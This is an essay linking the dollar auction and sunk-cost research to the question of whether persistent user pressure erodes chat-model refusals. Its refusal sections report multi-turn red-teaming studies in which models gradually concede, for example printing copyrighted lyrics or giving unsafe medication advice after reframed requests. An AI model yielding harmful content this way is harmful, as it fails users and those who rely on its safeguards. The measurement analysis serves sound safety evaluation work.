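# Escalation of commitment, the dollar auction, and whether repeated pressure wears down language-model refusals

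## Dollar auctions, refusals and the question that joins them

The dollar auction is a bidding game that the economist Martin Shubik described in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. Players often bid more than a dollar for the dollar. Teachers use the game as a classroom exercise, and theorists use it as a simple model of arms races and other contests in which both sides spend more than the prize is worth.

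Something that looks similar happens with chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model declines a request, the user keeps asking, and several messages later the model complies. It may be wrong to say that the model, like the bidder, gives way under accumulated pressure, and much of the problem with that description comes from how researchers count failures.

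### The auction

Suppose two bidders, Ann and Ben, compete for a dollar in steps of five cents. Ann opens at 5 cents, Ben bids 10, and Ann bids 15. When Ann's bid has reached 45 cents and Ben's 50, the auctioneer would collect 95 cents and still lose money on the sale. Then Ann bids 55. The two bids now total $1.05, so the auctioneer will make a profit and Ann and Ben are certain to lose money between them. But neither has much reason to consider their combined loss. Ben will lose 50 cents if he stops, but if he bids 60 and Ann stops, he will gain 40 cents.

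The bids climb until Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben a dollar. Neither can now profit by bidding higher. Ann loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. So she bids $1.05. Ben will now lose a dollar if he stops, but only 10 cents if he wins at $1.10, and the rules set no limit on how long this can continue.

The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Shubik's account of running the game at parties, where total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". He advised holding it when spirits were high and the guests had not yet begun to calculate. This is his recollection rather than experimental evidence, but he thought the pattern regular enough to call the game "a paradigm for escalation".

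A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Ann's standing bid is one, because she pays at least that much whether she goes on or stops. Suppose her last bid was b cents and Ben is five cents above her. If she quits, she loses b. If she tops Ben and wins, she pays b + 10 and receives 100, which leaves her with 90 − b. The gap between those two outcomes is 90 cents, and b has dropped out of it. Her position at 95 cents feels much worse than her position at 5 cents, yet the choice in front of her is the same: ten cents more for a chance at a dollar. (Whether that is a good bet depends on how likely Ben is to drop out, which is a matter for the theory of equilibrium bidding.)

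Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put into it. The "because" is the hard part to establish. Ann might bid $1.05 because she cannot bear to have wasted 95 cents. She might also be a cool calculator who ignores the 95 cents entirely and likes the odds on the next ten. An onlooker sees the same bid either way. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, make the point about time: a bidder may decide at the outset where to stop, but on reaching that price finds the earlier bids already sunk and the lead only one small step away. They note that others have blamed the sunk-cost fallacy for runaway bidding, and they suggest a plainer possibility, that the bidders simply fail to coordinate. (In their version every bidder pays, where Shubik charged only the top two. With two bidders the rules are identical.)

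### How a chat model comes to refuse

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or for risky medical instructions. A concession falls between refusal and compliance. It is a reply that grants a smaller or partial version of something the model would refuse to provide in full.

The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next set of probabilities. A different draw near the start can therefore change the whole reply. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, while higher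 temperatures give less likely tokens a greater chance. Another setting, the random seed, fixes the sequence of random draws.

So a model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another model label every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Even at temperature zero, where replies should not vary, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the labelling model. Most requests got the same label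 every time, and the variation was concentrated in certain kinds of request. In one model, the labels varied a lot for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

All of that concerns cold requests, meaning requests made as the first message of a new conversation. Later in a conversation, the model has more to work from. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* explains that the input at each turn consists of all the previous conversation plus the new message, and that the reply then becomes part of the input for later turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* similarly tells developers who manage a conversation by hand to append the model's previous output to the next request.

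The model generates each reply from the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies. If it made a concession at turn three, the text of that concession is part of its input at turn four. This is the nearest thing a chat model has to Ann's standing bid, but the likeness is loose, because Ann owes the auctioneer 95 cents and the model has no debt or loss from its earlier replies. Only the text carries forward, and the question is whether it changes what the model writes next.

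### One late failure, three explanations

Suppose a user asks for the complete lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the model refuses. Over the next few turns it offers a summary, then quotes a line or two, and at turn six it prints the whole song. The model's compliance at turn six has at least three possible explanations.

In one explanation, the model's earlier concessions made the full lyrics more likely, because the summary and the quoted lines were now in its input. Statisticians call this state dependence, which means that an earlier outcome itself changes the chance of a later one. This is the explanation that resembles escalation of commitment.

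Alternatively, the user may have got the lyrics by chance, because they asked repeatedly. If the model prints these lyrics one time in ten whenever anyone asks, a user who asks six times has about a 47% chance of getting them at least once, even though the earlier replies have no effect on the later ones.

Alternatively, the user's request may have changed during the conversation. By turn six, the user might have pasted in the lyrics and asked for a commentary on each line, and the model might have repeated the lines as it commented on them. In that case the model refused one request and granted a different one, but a judge who checks only whether lyrics appeared will record that the refusal broke down.

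These explanations can all be true of the same conversation, and a single transcript will not show how much each contributed. Many transcripts won't either, if they all combine the same factors. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open models each converse with a second copy of itself, which played a user persistently pursuing one harmful goal. An automated classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which stay in the context, may contribute to this decline, but they note that their design does not separate the effects of repetition, conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies.

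### Three ways to count

Researchers report failures over the course of a conversation in three ways, and the choice of method matters. Studies define failure differently, but for refusals it usually means a reply that a judge labels unsafe.

The hazard at a given turn is the chance that a conversation that has not yet failed will fail at that turn. The cumulative failure rate is the share of conversations that have failed at least once by that turn. Salmani and Lewis report the safe-response rate, which is the share of all replies at a given turn that the judge labels safe, including replies in conversations that failed earlier.

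Here are ten invented conversations of four turns each, with all three measures worked out underneath.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 7 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
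| 8 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 9 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **Hazard** | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| **Cumulative failure rate** | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| **Safe-response rate** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The refusals in this table don't wear down. Two replies in ten are unsafe at turn one, and two in ten are unsafe at turn four. The hazard varies around 20%, as expected with so few conversations. The cumulative failure rate still triples, so a chart of that rate alone would make the refusals appear to weaken.

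The cumulative rate has no way to go down. Once a conversation has failed it stays in the count, so each turn can only add to the total. The algebra comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, apply it to models that abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Write h(t) for the hazard at turn t. The share of conversations still free of failure after turn t is then

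S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the cumulative failure rate is 1 − S(t). In the invented table, S(4) is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.80, or 0.40, which leaves the 60% in the last column. No factor in the product can be larger than one, so S(t) never grows and the cumulative rate never shrinks. It stays level only across turns where the hazard is exactly zero. A rising cumulative rate is therefore what one would see from a model whose resistance is eroding, from one whose resistance is constant, and from one that is becoming harder to move but still slips now and then. The standing bid in a dollar auction has the same property: it can only go up, whatever the bidders' reasons.

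The rise can occur even without a conversation. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes prompts that a model normally refuses, samples ten replies to each, and reports the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten. Each reply is sampled without the others in the model's input, so no concession can build on an earlier one. Even so, sampling ten more replies to each prompt could only raise the share or leave it unchanged.

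The hazard is more informative because it can rise or fall. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated it for a task very different from refusals. In their version of the marshmallow test, a model can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Some models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, took the small reward mostly in an early spike, which does not look like slow erosion.

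In real conversations, the three measures can follow different trends. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn scripts in which a user describes a serious medical condition, says they intend to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication. They ran every script on eight models, for a total of 4,000 conversations, and an automated judge marked each reply as safe, a partial leak or unsafe. If only the unsafe label counts as failure, the hazard calculated from their counts is 26% at turn one, 54% at turn two and 17% at turn three. The cumulative failure rate rises from 26% to 66% to 72%. The safe-response rate drops from 73% to 30% and then recovers to 38%.

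At turn three, the cumulative rate is still getting worse, but the hazard has fallen by more than two thirds. The safe-response rate has improved a little but is still very low, because only 225 of the 2,122 unsafe replies at that turn were first failures and the rest came from conversations that had already failed. Another 495 conversations that were unsafe at turn two were safe again at turn three. Jamil and Schmitt still count these as failures, which is reasonable because the user already has the information.

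The cumulative rate could not show erosion, and the jump in the hazard from 26% to 54% at turn two does not establish it either, because the scripts reframed the request at that turn, in one of seven ways, instead of repeating it. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the unsafe rate at turn two ranged from 21.5% for one kind of reframing to 79.9% for another. Jamil and Schmitt did not assign the reframings at random, so these figures are only descriptive, but with a difference that large, the change of framing could account for the whole jump. Ruling that out would require knowing how often the reframed request, with the medical details included, gets an unsafe reply when a user opens a conversation with it. The three-turn scripts do not test that.

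## How rational, random and sunk-cost bidders behave in a dollar auction

Whether Ann should pay another ten cents for a chance at the dollar depends on how likely Ben is to quit. Game theorists analyze such choices by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. The dollar auction has several. In some, the auction ends after one bid. In another, each bidder chooses at random whether to bid again or quit, and a few auctions run well past a dollar even though neither bidder considers the money already spent.

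### Bidders who quit at random

Suppose Ben quits with probability q whenever he falls behind. If Ann raises, she pays the cost of a raise, c. With probability q Ben then quits and she gets the prize, v. Otherwise he tops her bid, and she is behind again with the same choice to make. Assume for now that a trailing bidder has nothing further to gain on average. Ann's expected gain from raising is then

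q × v − c.

If this is above zero, she should always raise, and if it is below zero, she should quit at once. She is indifferent only when it is zero, which means q = c/v, or 10% when c is 10 cents and v is a dollar. Raising and quitting are then both worth zero to her, which matches the assumption about trailing bidders. The same calculation applies to Ben, so if each of them quits 10% of the time when behind, neither can do better by changing strategy.

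Ann's standing bid appears nowhere in the formula, so she is as likely to quit at 15 cents as at 15 dollars. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, prove the general result: when bids rise in steps of δ and only two bidders remain active, the trailing bidder quits with probability 2δ/v in every round. (They also find equilibria with three active bidders, in which the one in third place keeps trying to leap to the front.)

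Bidders can appear to act at random without deliberately randomising. Augenblick's *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* borrows the game theorist John Harsanyi's idea that small private events, such as a passing thought or a dog that needs walking, tip a bidder towards bidding or holding back. Rivals can't see these events, so the behaviour looks random to them.

If Ann has bid 5 cents and Ben 10, and whoever is trailing raises nine times in ten, there is a 39% chance that the two bids together pass a dollar and the auctioneer makes a profit. There is about a 14% chance that the leading bid alone passes a dollar, and in roughly one auction in twenty the total reaches three dollars. The auctioneer still only breaks even on average. No equilibrium gives the auctioneer an average profit, at least when bidders care only about money, because anyone who expected to lose money on average could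 stay out and lose nothing.

Shubik's party auctions, with totals of three to five dollars, could therefore have come from this unlucky tail. A single long auction is very weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Chance would be a less likely explanation if a series of auctions took in more than the prize on average, or if the quitting rate changed as the bids grew.

### Bidders who know when to stop

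In the simplest equilibria, one bidder always raises and the other never bids. If Ann is the one who raises, Ben is right to stay out because she would top any bid he made, and Ann is right to bid because Ben won't answer. She gets the dollar for a nickel. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2018) prove that these plans remain best from every point in the game, including points that following the plans would never reach. It is not an equilibrium for both bidders always to stop, because if Ben is certain to stop, Ann can take the dollar for almost nothing. Lescanne and Perrinel believed it was one until they failed to prove it with Coq, a program for checking proofs.

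*International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) solved a version in which the players have limited budgets and can jump to any higher bid. If each player has $2.50 and bids must be multiples of five cents, the first player should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

Rational players reason backward from the largest possible bid, $2.50, which wins because nobody can top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 would raise to $2.50 if outbid, since another 95 cents buys a dollar for certain. From $1.50, the raise would cost a full dollar and gain nothing. A bid of $1.55 is therefore a credible threat to bid $2.50, and a rival who has bid less does best to quit. By the same logic, a player at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. So if Ann opens at 60 cents, Ben would have to bid $1.55 to make her quit, which is more than the one-dollar prize is worth,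 and he doesn't bid.

O'Neill concluded that the auction is not a trap in itself and "exploits some irrationality in the bidders' behavior". But his solution requires bidders to judge each other's budgets precisely, because an error of 5 cents could make the opening bid badly wrong. By the same backward reasoning, players with $2.85 each should open at 95 cents, and players with $2.90 each at 5 cents.

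The example also shows that when bidders have firm limits, someone who has already bid more may have good reason to be less inclined to quit. Ann's 60 cents are sunk, but they bring her closer to a bid that would end the auction, so finishing costs her less than it would cost Ben.

The backward reasoning starts from the largest possible bid, so it can't be used when bids have no cap. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, argues that economists were wrong to extend results from capped auctions to uncapped ones, and that endless escalation can be rational. At any turn, Ann may believe that Ben will stop bidding from then on, in which case raising is her part of one of the equilibria above. Ben may believe the same about Ann. If they both keep believing this, the bids climb forever, even though each bidder is always following a strategy from some equilibrium.

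The weak point in the argument is that Ann and Ben follow different equilibria. Each expects the other to quit at every turn, and neither learns from being wrong every time. The random equilibrium doesn't require bidders to ignore their mistakes, because Ann's belief that Ben has a 10% chance of quitting is correct. Its auctions can last a long time, but they all end. Lescanne's conclusion also depends on bidders assuming their resources are infinite. Although real bidders' resources are finite, people might think this way in a speculative bubble.

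### What past bids do to a sunk-cost bidder

Augenblick adds the sunk-cost fallacy to the same model by changing one term. A bidder who has already spent b treats the prize as worth v + θb instead of v, where θ (theta) measures how much past spending raises the prize's value to the bidder. When θ is zero, past spending has no effect, and when it is one, every dollar spent makes the prize seem a dollar more valuable. Augenblick assumes that bidders don't anticipate this effect in themselves or their rivals.

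For Ann and Ben, the chance of quitting becomes c/(v + θb), which shrinks as the bidder's own bid grows. The table compares this chance with those of the random bidder and of a bidder who would pay 50 cents for the pleasure of winning.

| Bidder's own standing bid | Random bidder | Bidder who enjoys winning | Sunk-cost bidder (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 10% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 50 cents | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
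| $1 | 10% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| $2 | 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| $4 | 10% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

The bidder who enjoys winning and the sunk-cost bidder both pay too much, so you can't tell them apart by the auctioneer's profits. But enjoyment of winning lowers the quitting rate by the same amount throughout the auction, while sunk costs make quitting rarer the longer the bidder stays in.

The same test applies to refusals, with the direction reversed. A run of refusals ends at the first failure, so the equivalent of the quitting rate is the hazard, the chance that the model fails on a given turn after refusing on all the earlier ones. The hazard should stay level if persistence only gives the user more chances, and rise if each concession makes the next more likely.

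### What people do in the auction

Teger's *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980) presented the auction as a game for large groups and for the laboratory, and linked continued bidding to the feeling of having too much invested to quit. The most extreme result comes from a class of about 70 executive MBA students, in which Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill twice. The winning bid was $54 the first time and $2,000 the second. Hafenbrädl and Woike point out in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* that nobody made the bidders pay $2,000, and that the bidders may have expected this.

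Hafenbrädl and Woike tested whether people would still overbid in a quiet room, with real payments and no audience. After correctly answering questions about the rules, students bid anonymously by computer, in groups of four, for 10 Swiss francs. The winner paid more than 10 francs in six of the seven groups. The highest bid averaged 14.64 francs and the second-highest 13.89, so the auctioneer collected an average of about 28.50 francs for each 10-franc prize.

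Chance can't easily explain these results. If bidders quit at random, the leading bid would pass the value of the prize in about one in seven two-bidder auctions, and average takings of nearly three times the prize are far above what any equilibrium allows among bidders who care only about money. These people were overbidding, but not necessarily because of sunk costs. Bidders who enjoy winning, or who keep expecting the others to give up, would overbid too. Seven auctions are also too few to show whether quitting became rarer as the bids rose.

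When the same groups played again, average takings fell to 9.71 francs, just under the value of the prize, and only one winner overpaid. Experienced executives, also in seven groups, took longer to learn. Four of their winners overpaid the first time, and three did the second time.

The improvement is evidence about whether people simply misunderstand the game. The students had passed a test on the rules, so they knew that the runner-up pays. But people can know a rule without foreseeing what others will do under it. They quickly learn what to expect from a first auction, or from reading about someone else's. When Hafenbrädl and Woike showed new students the results of the earlier groups, the winner overpaid in only one group of seven. Asking students to set their own spending limit helped much less. Of 28 students, 11 broke their limit, and one auction reached 111 francs.

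Two larger experiments, with 193 and 1,001 people, moved the auction online. The prize was 50 cents, and participants knew they were bidding against a computer program, which kept outbidding them until the price reached $1.10. In the smaller experiment, 54% of people with no special preparation bid more than 50 cents, as did 55% of those who had first imagined being outbid at 48 cents and decided what they would do. In the larger one, only 26% did, and the average highest bid was 42 cents. Hafenbrädl and Woike found the drop hard to explain, and suggest that the money at stake may have been a larger part of what participants expected to earn. Information about other people's losses again helped, lowering the average to 34 cents. Setting a limit again didn't help, and 61% of those who set one went over it.

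*The Dollar Auction Game: A laboratory comparison between Individuals and Groups* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) tested whether teams do better than individuals. Sixteen people bid alone and 32 bid in teams of two for a prize worth one euro. Each person or team faced the same opponent for all ten rounds. The teams bid less on average. Each comparison used 80 results per treatment, but these came from only eight pairs of opponents, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

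Morone and colleagues also report that both individuals and teams departed from the theoretical equilibrium, in which the winner bids the minimum and the loser bids nothing. Any auction in which both sides bid departs from that equilibrium, including one between bidders who quit at random. In the questionnaire, many participants said they had been trying to minimize their losses. Morone and colleagues read this as a sunk-cost effect, but a bidder who ignores sunk costs could give the same answer.

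### Rivalry and spite

People may also overbid just because they want to beat the other bidder. Hafenbrädl and Woike tested this with an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays. Bidders still competed, but the highest bid averaged 9.46 francs, compared with 14.64 in the dollar auction. The researchers take this as evidence that the pleasure of winning doesn't fully explain the overbidding.

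It does show that rivalry alone is not enough, but the change of rules also changed what the next bid could gain. In an ordinary auction, someone who has just been outbid at ten francs loses nothing by quitting and can only lose by going on. In the dollar auction, half a franc buys another chance at ten francs however high the bidding has gone, so even a bidder who ignored past spending would go higher than in an ordinary auction.

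The online participants' comments suggest several motives for bidding. One wanted to "inflict financial damage" on the computer. Another had planned to stop at 25 cents but, having already lost that much, decided it made sense to go for the whole prize. People who reported stronger positive feelings during the game also tended to bid more, though they gave those ratings afterwards, when they knew the outcome.

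Constant spite would have the same effect as enjoyment of winning. If Ben loses, he misses out on the dollar whatever the price, so a spiteful Ann gets the same satisfaction from winning at every level, and her quitting rate is low but steady. Anger that builds up is harder to distinguish from sunk-cost thinking. If Ann grows more determined with each exchange, her quitting rate falls just as it would if she were thinking about the money she had already bid.

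### Penny auctions

Testing whether the quitting rate falls requires many more auctions than a laboratory can run. Augenblick found them on Swoopo, a commercial website that sold televisions, appliances and other prizes by penny auction. Each bid cost a non-refundable fee, 75 cents in the United States, and made the bidder the leader. The leader won if nobody else bid before a short timer ran out. The winner also paid the final price, which started at zero and rose with each bid by 15 cents in most auctions, and by one cent or not at all in others. Unlike in the dollar auction, every bidder lost their fees, and a newcomer could take the lead without matching what others had spent.

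The equilibrium is nearly the same as Ann and Ben's. If a bid costs c, the prize is worth v and the price rises by k with each bid, then after t bids the auction should end with probability c/(v − tk). If the price stays fixed, this probability is c/v after every bid. With a $150 prize and 75-cent bids, for example, the current leader should have a 1 in 200 chance of winning each time. A rising price makes the prize a worse bargain, so the auction should become more likely to end with each bid.

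Augenblick's data covered about 166,000 auctions between 2005 and 2009. Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half of them because many ended early and cheaply, as we would expect if bidders quit at random. But across all the auctions, bidders paid 51% more than the goods were worth, which doesn't fit random quitting. More than 2,000 auctions were for cash, and those brought in an average of 204% of the face value, so bidders overestimating the value of goods such as televisions could explain only part of the overpayment.

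Augenblick then compared the observed ending rate with the equilibrium rate at each stage. In most auctions the two were close at the beginning, but the observed rate fell further below the equilibrium rate as the auction went on. Eventually it was only about a quarter to a third of the equilibrium rate, so a 75-cent bid bought a chance of winning worth only 18 to 24 cents.

This trend separates sunk costs from a steady taste for winning or for risk. The roughly one in sixteen auctions where the price rose by a cent are an exception. Their ending rate was too low from the start, when nobody had yet spent much, and Augenblick acknowledges that sunk costs can't explain that.

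Other motives probably contributed. Platt, Price and Tappen, who analysed some of the same auctions, could explain the ending times by assuming that bidders like risk and value the goods differently. When Augenblick allowed for risk-seeking and enjoyment of winning, both played a part, but the estimated sunk-cost effect hardly changed. A rough calculation puts the effect at a little over one dollar of imagined value for each dollar a bidder had spent, close to the θ of one in the table above. Augenblick warns that this may be too high, because the calculation doesn't fully allow for differences between auctions.

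### Whether only the keenest bidders are left

Suppose half of all bidders have a fixed 20% chance of quitting at each decision and the other half have a fixed 2% chance. At the first decision, the average quitting rate is 11%. After ten decisions, most of the quick quitters have gone, and the average among the remaining bidders is about 4%. After twenty, it is close to 2%. The average has fallen by about four fifths, even though no bidder was influenced by past spending.

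Statisticians call lasting differences between bidders or between requests heterogeneity. These differences can look like a sunk-cost effect in an auction, and they can hide the erosion of refusals under repeated pressure. Refusals that give way easily do so early, so the ones that remain are more resistant. This lowers the hazard, which is the chance that a refusal that has held so far gives way at the next attempt.

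In the online dollar auctions, hardly anybody who had read about others' losses stopped between about 50 cents and $1.10. They either dropped out by the time the price reached the value of the prize or stayed to the end. Hafenbrädl and Woike suggest that these two groups may be different types of people.

Augenblick could check this because a second set of records identified the individual users, 129,000 people who placed 13 million bids. Users who had made only a few bids in an auction had more than a 10% chance of leaving after the next one, while the chance was below 1% for those who had made hundreds. Augenblick then compared each user's behavior in auctions where they had spent more and auctions where they had spent less. The association between past spending and staying shrank by about 40%, so a good part of it came from differences between people. But when a user's own spending doubled,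 their chance of leaving still fell by about 1.9 percentage points.

Some of the remaining effect may have come from automated bidding. Swoopo let users have a program bid for them, and it placed over 60% of the bids in these records. A user who sets the program to keep bidding up to some price doesn't reconsider at each step. In auctions where the program was banned, the effect was smaller but still clear.

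Two other findings fit a sunk-cost effect well. Money a user had recently lost in other auctions made almost no difference, so the effect didn't come from a general mood after losing. Among users who had left the site for more than ten minutes, those who had spent more in an auction were more likely to return to it, which the excitement of the moment doesn't easily explain. The effect faded with practice and was close to zero among users who had placed tens of thousands of bids.

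Comparing users with themselves doesn't account for changes in how much they want an item. A person may want the same camera more on Tuesday than on Monday, perhaps because a birthday is coming, and therefore both spend more and be slower to quit. Augenblick's remedy is to randomize the spending, either by rejecting some bids at random or by drawing a bid's cost at random after the bidder has placed it. Nobody could do that to Swoopo's past auctions. Experimenters have more control when the investment is invented, as in the task Barry Staw devised in 1976, where they decide who made the original losing choice.

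## Escalation of commitment in human investment experiments

### Staw's two-stage task

Staw's subjects were 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each played a financial officer at a company whose income was falling. In the first stage, $10 million went to one of the company's two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some subjects chose the division themselves, and others learned that another officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, or the reverse. In the second stage, each subject split a further $20 million between the divisions, and Staw recorded how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

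Subjects gave that division more money if they had chosen it themselves, and also if it had done badly. The two effects compounded, so subjects committed the most when they had chosen a division that then did badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification: giving up on the division would mean admitting a mistake, and investing more puts off the admission.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, put Staw's original effects at about half a standard deviation each, which is a moderate size. They then repeated the task online with 400 people. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that went to the division chosen first:

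| | Subject made the first choice | Another officer made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Division did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People again favored a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less to a failing division than to a successful one, the opposite of Staw's result, and even people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. Having chosen a division raised its funding by about $2.5 million if it was successful and $1.4 million if it was failing. If people invest to justify their earlier choice, this effect should be larger after a failure, because a success needs no justification.

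Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), found even less evidence of escalation. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to successful divisions, and it made no difference who had chosen them. However, they left out a step in which Staw's responsible subjects wrote a short defense of their first choice, because they thought it would confound the result by fixing the choice in people's memories. Writing the defense could also be part of what makes people feel they have something to justify.

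The responsibility effect may have a simpler explanation in people's initial preferences. Someone who picks the consumer division probably thinks it is the better business, while someone who inherits that choice may have preferred the other division. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey made this argument in 2009, and in their experiments initial preferences accounted for the whole effect. Penny auctions raise the same problem, because the bidders who persist may have been the keenest from the start.

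Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, used a simplified poker game for real money to test whether being responsible for an initial investment makes people more likely to keep investing. At each step, a player could pay to reveal another card or fold and keep the remaining points. In some rounds, the computer had already paid for one or more cards before the player took over. Players were more likely to keep paying after their own bets than after the computer's, even when the chance of losing was the same. In two further experiments, people were also more likely to continue if they preferred the initial investment, but responsibility had a separate effect. Players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after an algorithm's, even though the algorithm's bets were optimal.

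People seem to stick with their own choices somewhat more than with other people's. The evidence that failure makes them invest more is much weaker.

### Theatre tickets, ski trips and frozen dinners

Staw varied who had made the investment, but testing whether the amount spent matters requires varying the amount. Arkes and Blumer (1985) did this with real money in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They let people decide to buy and only then drew the price at random, much as Augenblick later recommended for auctions.

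Arkes and Blumer studied the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre in 1982. Each paid $15, $13 or $8, and the ticket seller said the lower prices were a promotion. The researchers dropped six people who were buying as couples, since partners would decide together whether to go. To count attendance, they collected color-coded ticket stubs after each play.

| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
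|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each, on average, than people in the other two groups. All three groups could see the same plays at no further charge, and because they were assigned at random, they should have been equally fond of theatre. The difference had mostly disappeared by the second half.

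This is one of the best designs in the field, but its evidence is weak. The first-half differences are significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the full-price group would come more often. Over the whole season, price had no significant effect. A $2 discount cut attendance by 0.8 plays, but a further $5 off made almost no difference. If people came because of the money they had already spent, those who paid $8 should have come least. Perhaps any discount makes a season seem less worth attending.

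Arkes and Blumer's other studies were questionnaires. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, and then found that both were on the same weekend and neither was refundable. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students that they had won a free trip and could choose either one, 44 of 86 picked the $100 trip. Those students had spent nothing, so they weren't honoring a sunk cost. Both groups may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

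The frozen-dinner question avoids that problem. Respondents imagined buying a TV dinner on sale for $3, then an identical one for $5 because a friend was coming over. After they had heated both, the friend canceled, and they could eat only one. Of 89 respondents, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner, and two chose the $3 one. Since the dinners were identical and already paid for, it is hard to see any reason to prefer the $5 one other than its higher price. The effect is clear, though it appeared in only about a quarter of respondents.

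The largest effect came from a question about an airline company building a plane that radar can't detect. The company has spent 90% of a $10 million budget when a competitor brings out a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million. In a version where the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed spending $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 said they would go ahead.

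The two groups faced different choices. The first could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the second would get only a $1 million plane for the same money. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and tried a version in which the new project cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes, but finishing the plane now cost ten times as much as it did for the company that had already started. In none of the versions could a company that had spent nothing get the $10 million plane for $1 million, so the results don't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of the bargain it created.

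### Four proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people escalate their commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of language models on investment tasks, lists personal accountability, sunk costs and nearness to completion. Psychologists usually explain the effect of sunk costs by how people experience losses or by a dislike of waste.

The explanation based on losses comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied this to someone deciding whether to go to a game in a snowstorm. Suppose a loss of x dollars hurts by the square root of x, the ticket cost $16, and sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $9. For a person with a free ticket, the storm hurts by √9, or 3. For a person who paid, it raises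 the total hurt from √16 to √25, or from 4 to 5, an increase of only 1. If the game is worth 2 on the same scale, the person who paid will go and the person with the free ticket will stay home.

Prospect theory also holds that people especially dislike sure losses. Stopping a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of recovering the money.

Arkes and Blumer preferred a different explanation, that people hate to waste things or to look wasteful. Dislike of waste can also stop people from spending, when a new purchase would make an earlier one look like a waste. In another of their questions, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a very good press for $10,000. Of the students who imagined that they had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press. Only 53% would if they had just bought a new press, although the one on offer was just as large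 an improvement on the press they had.

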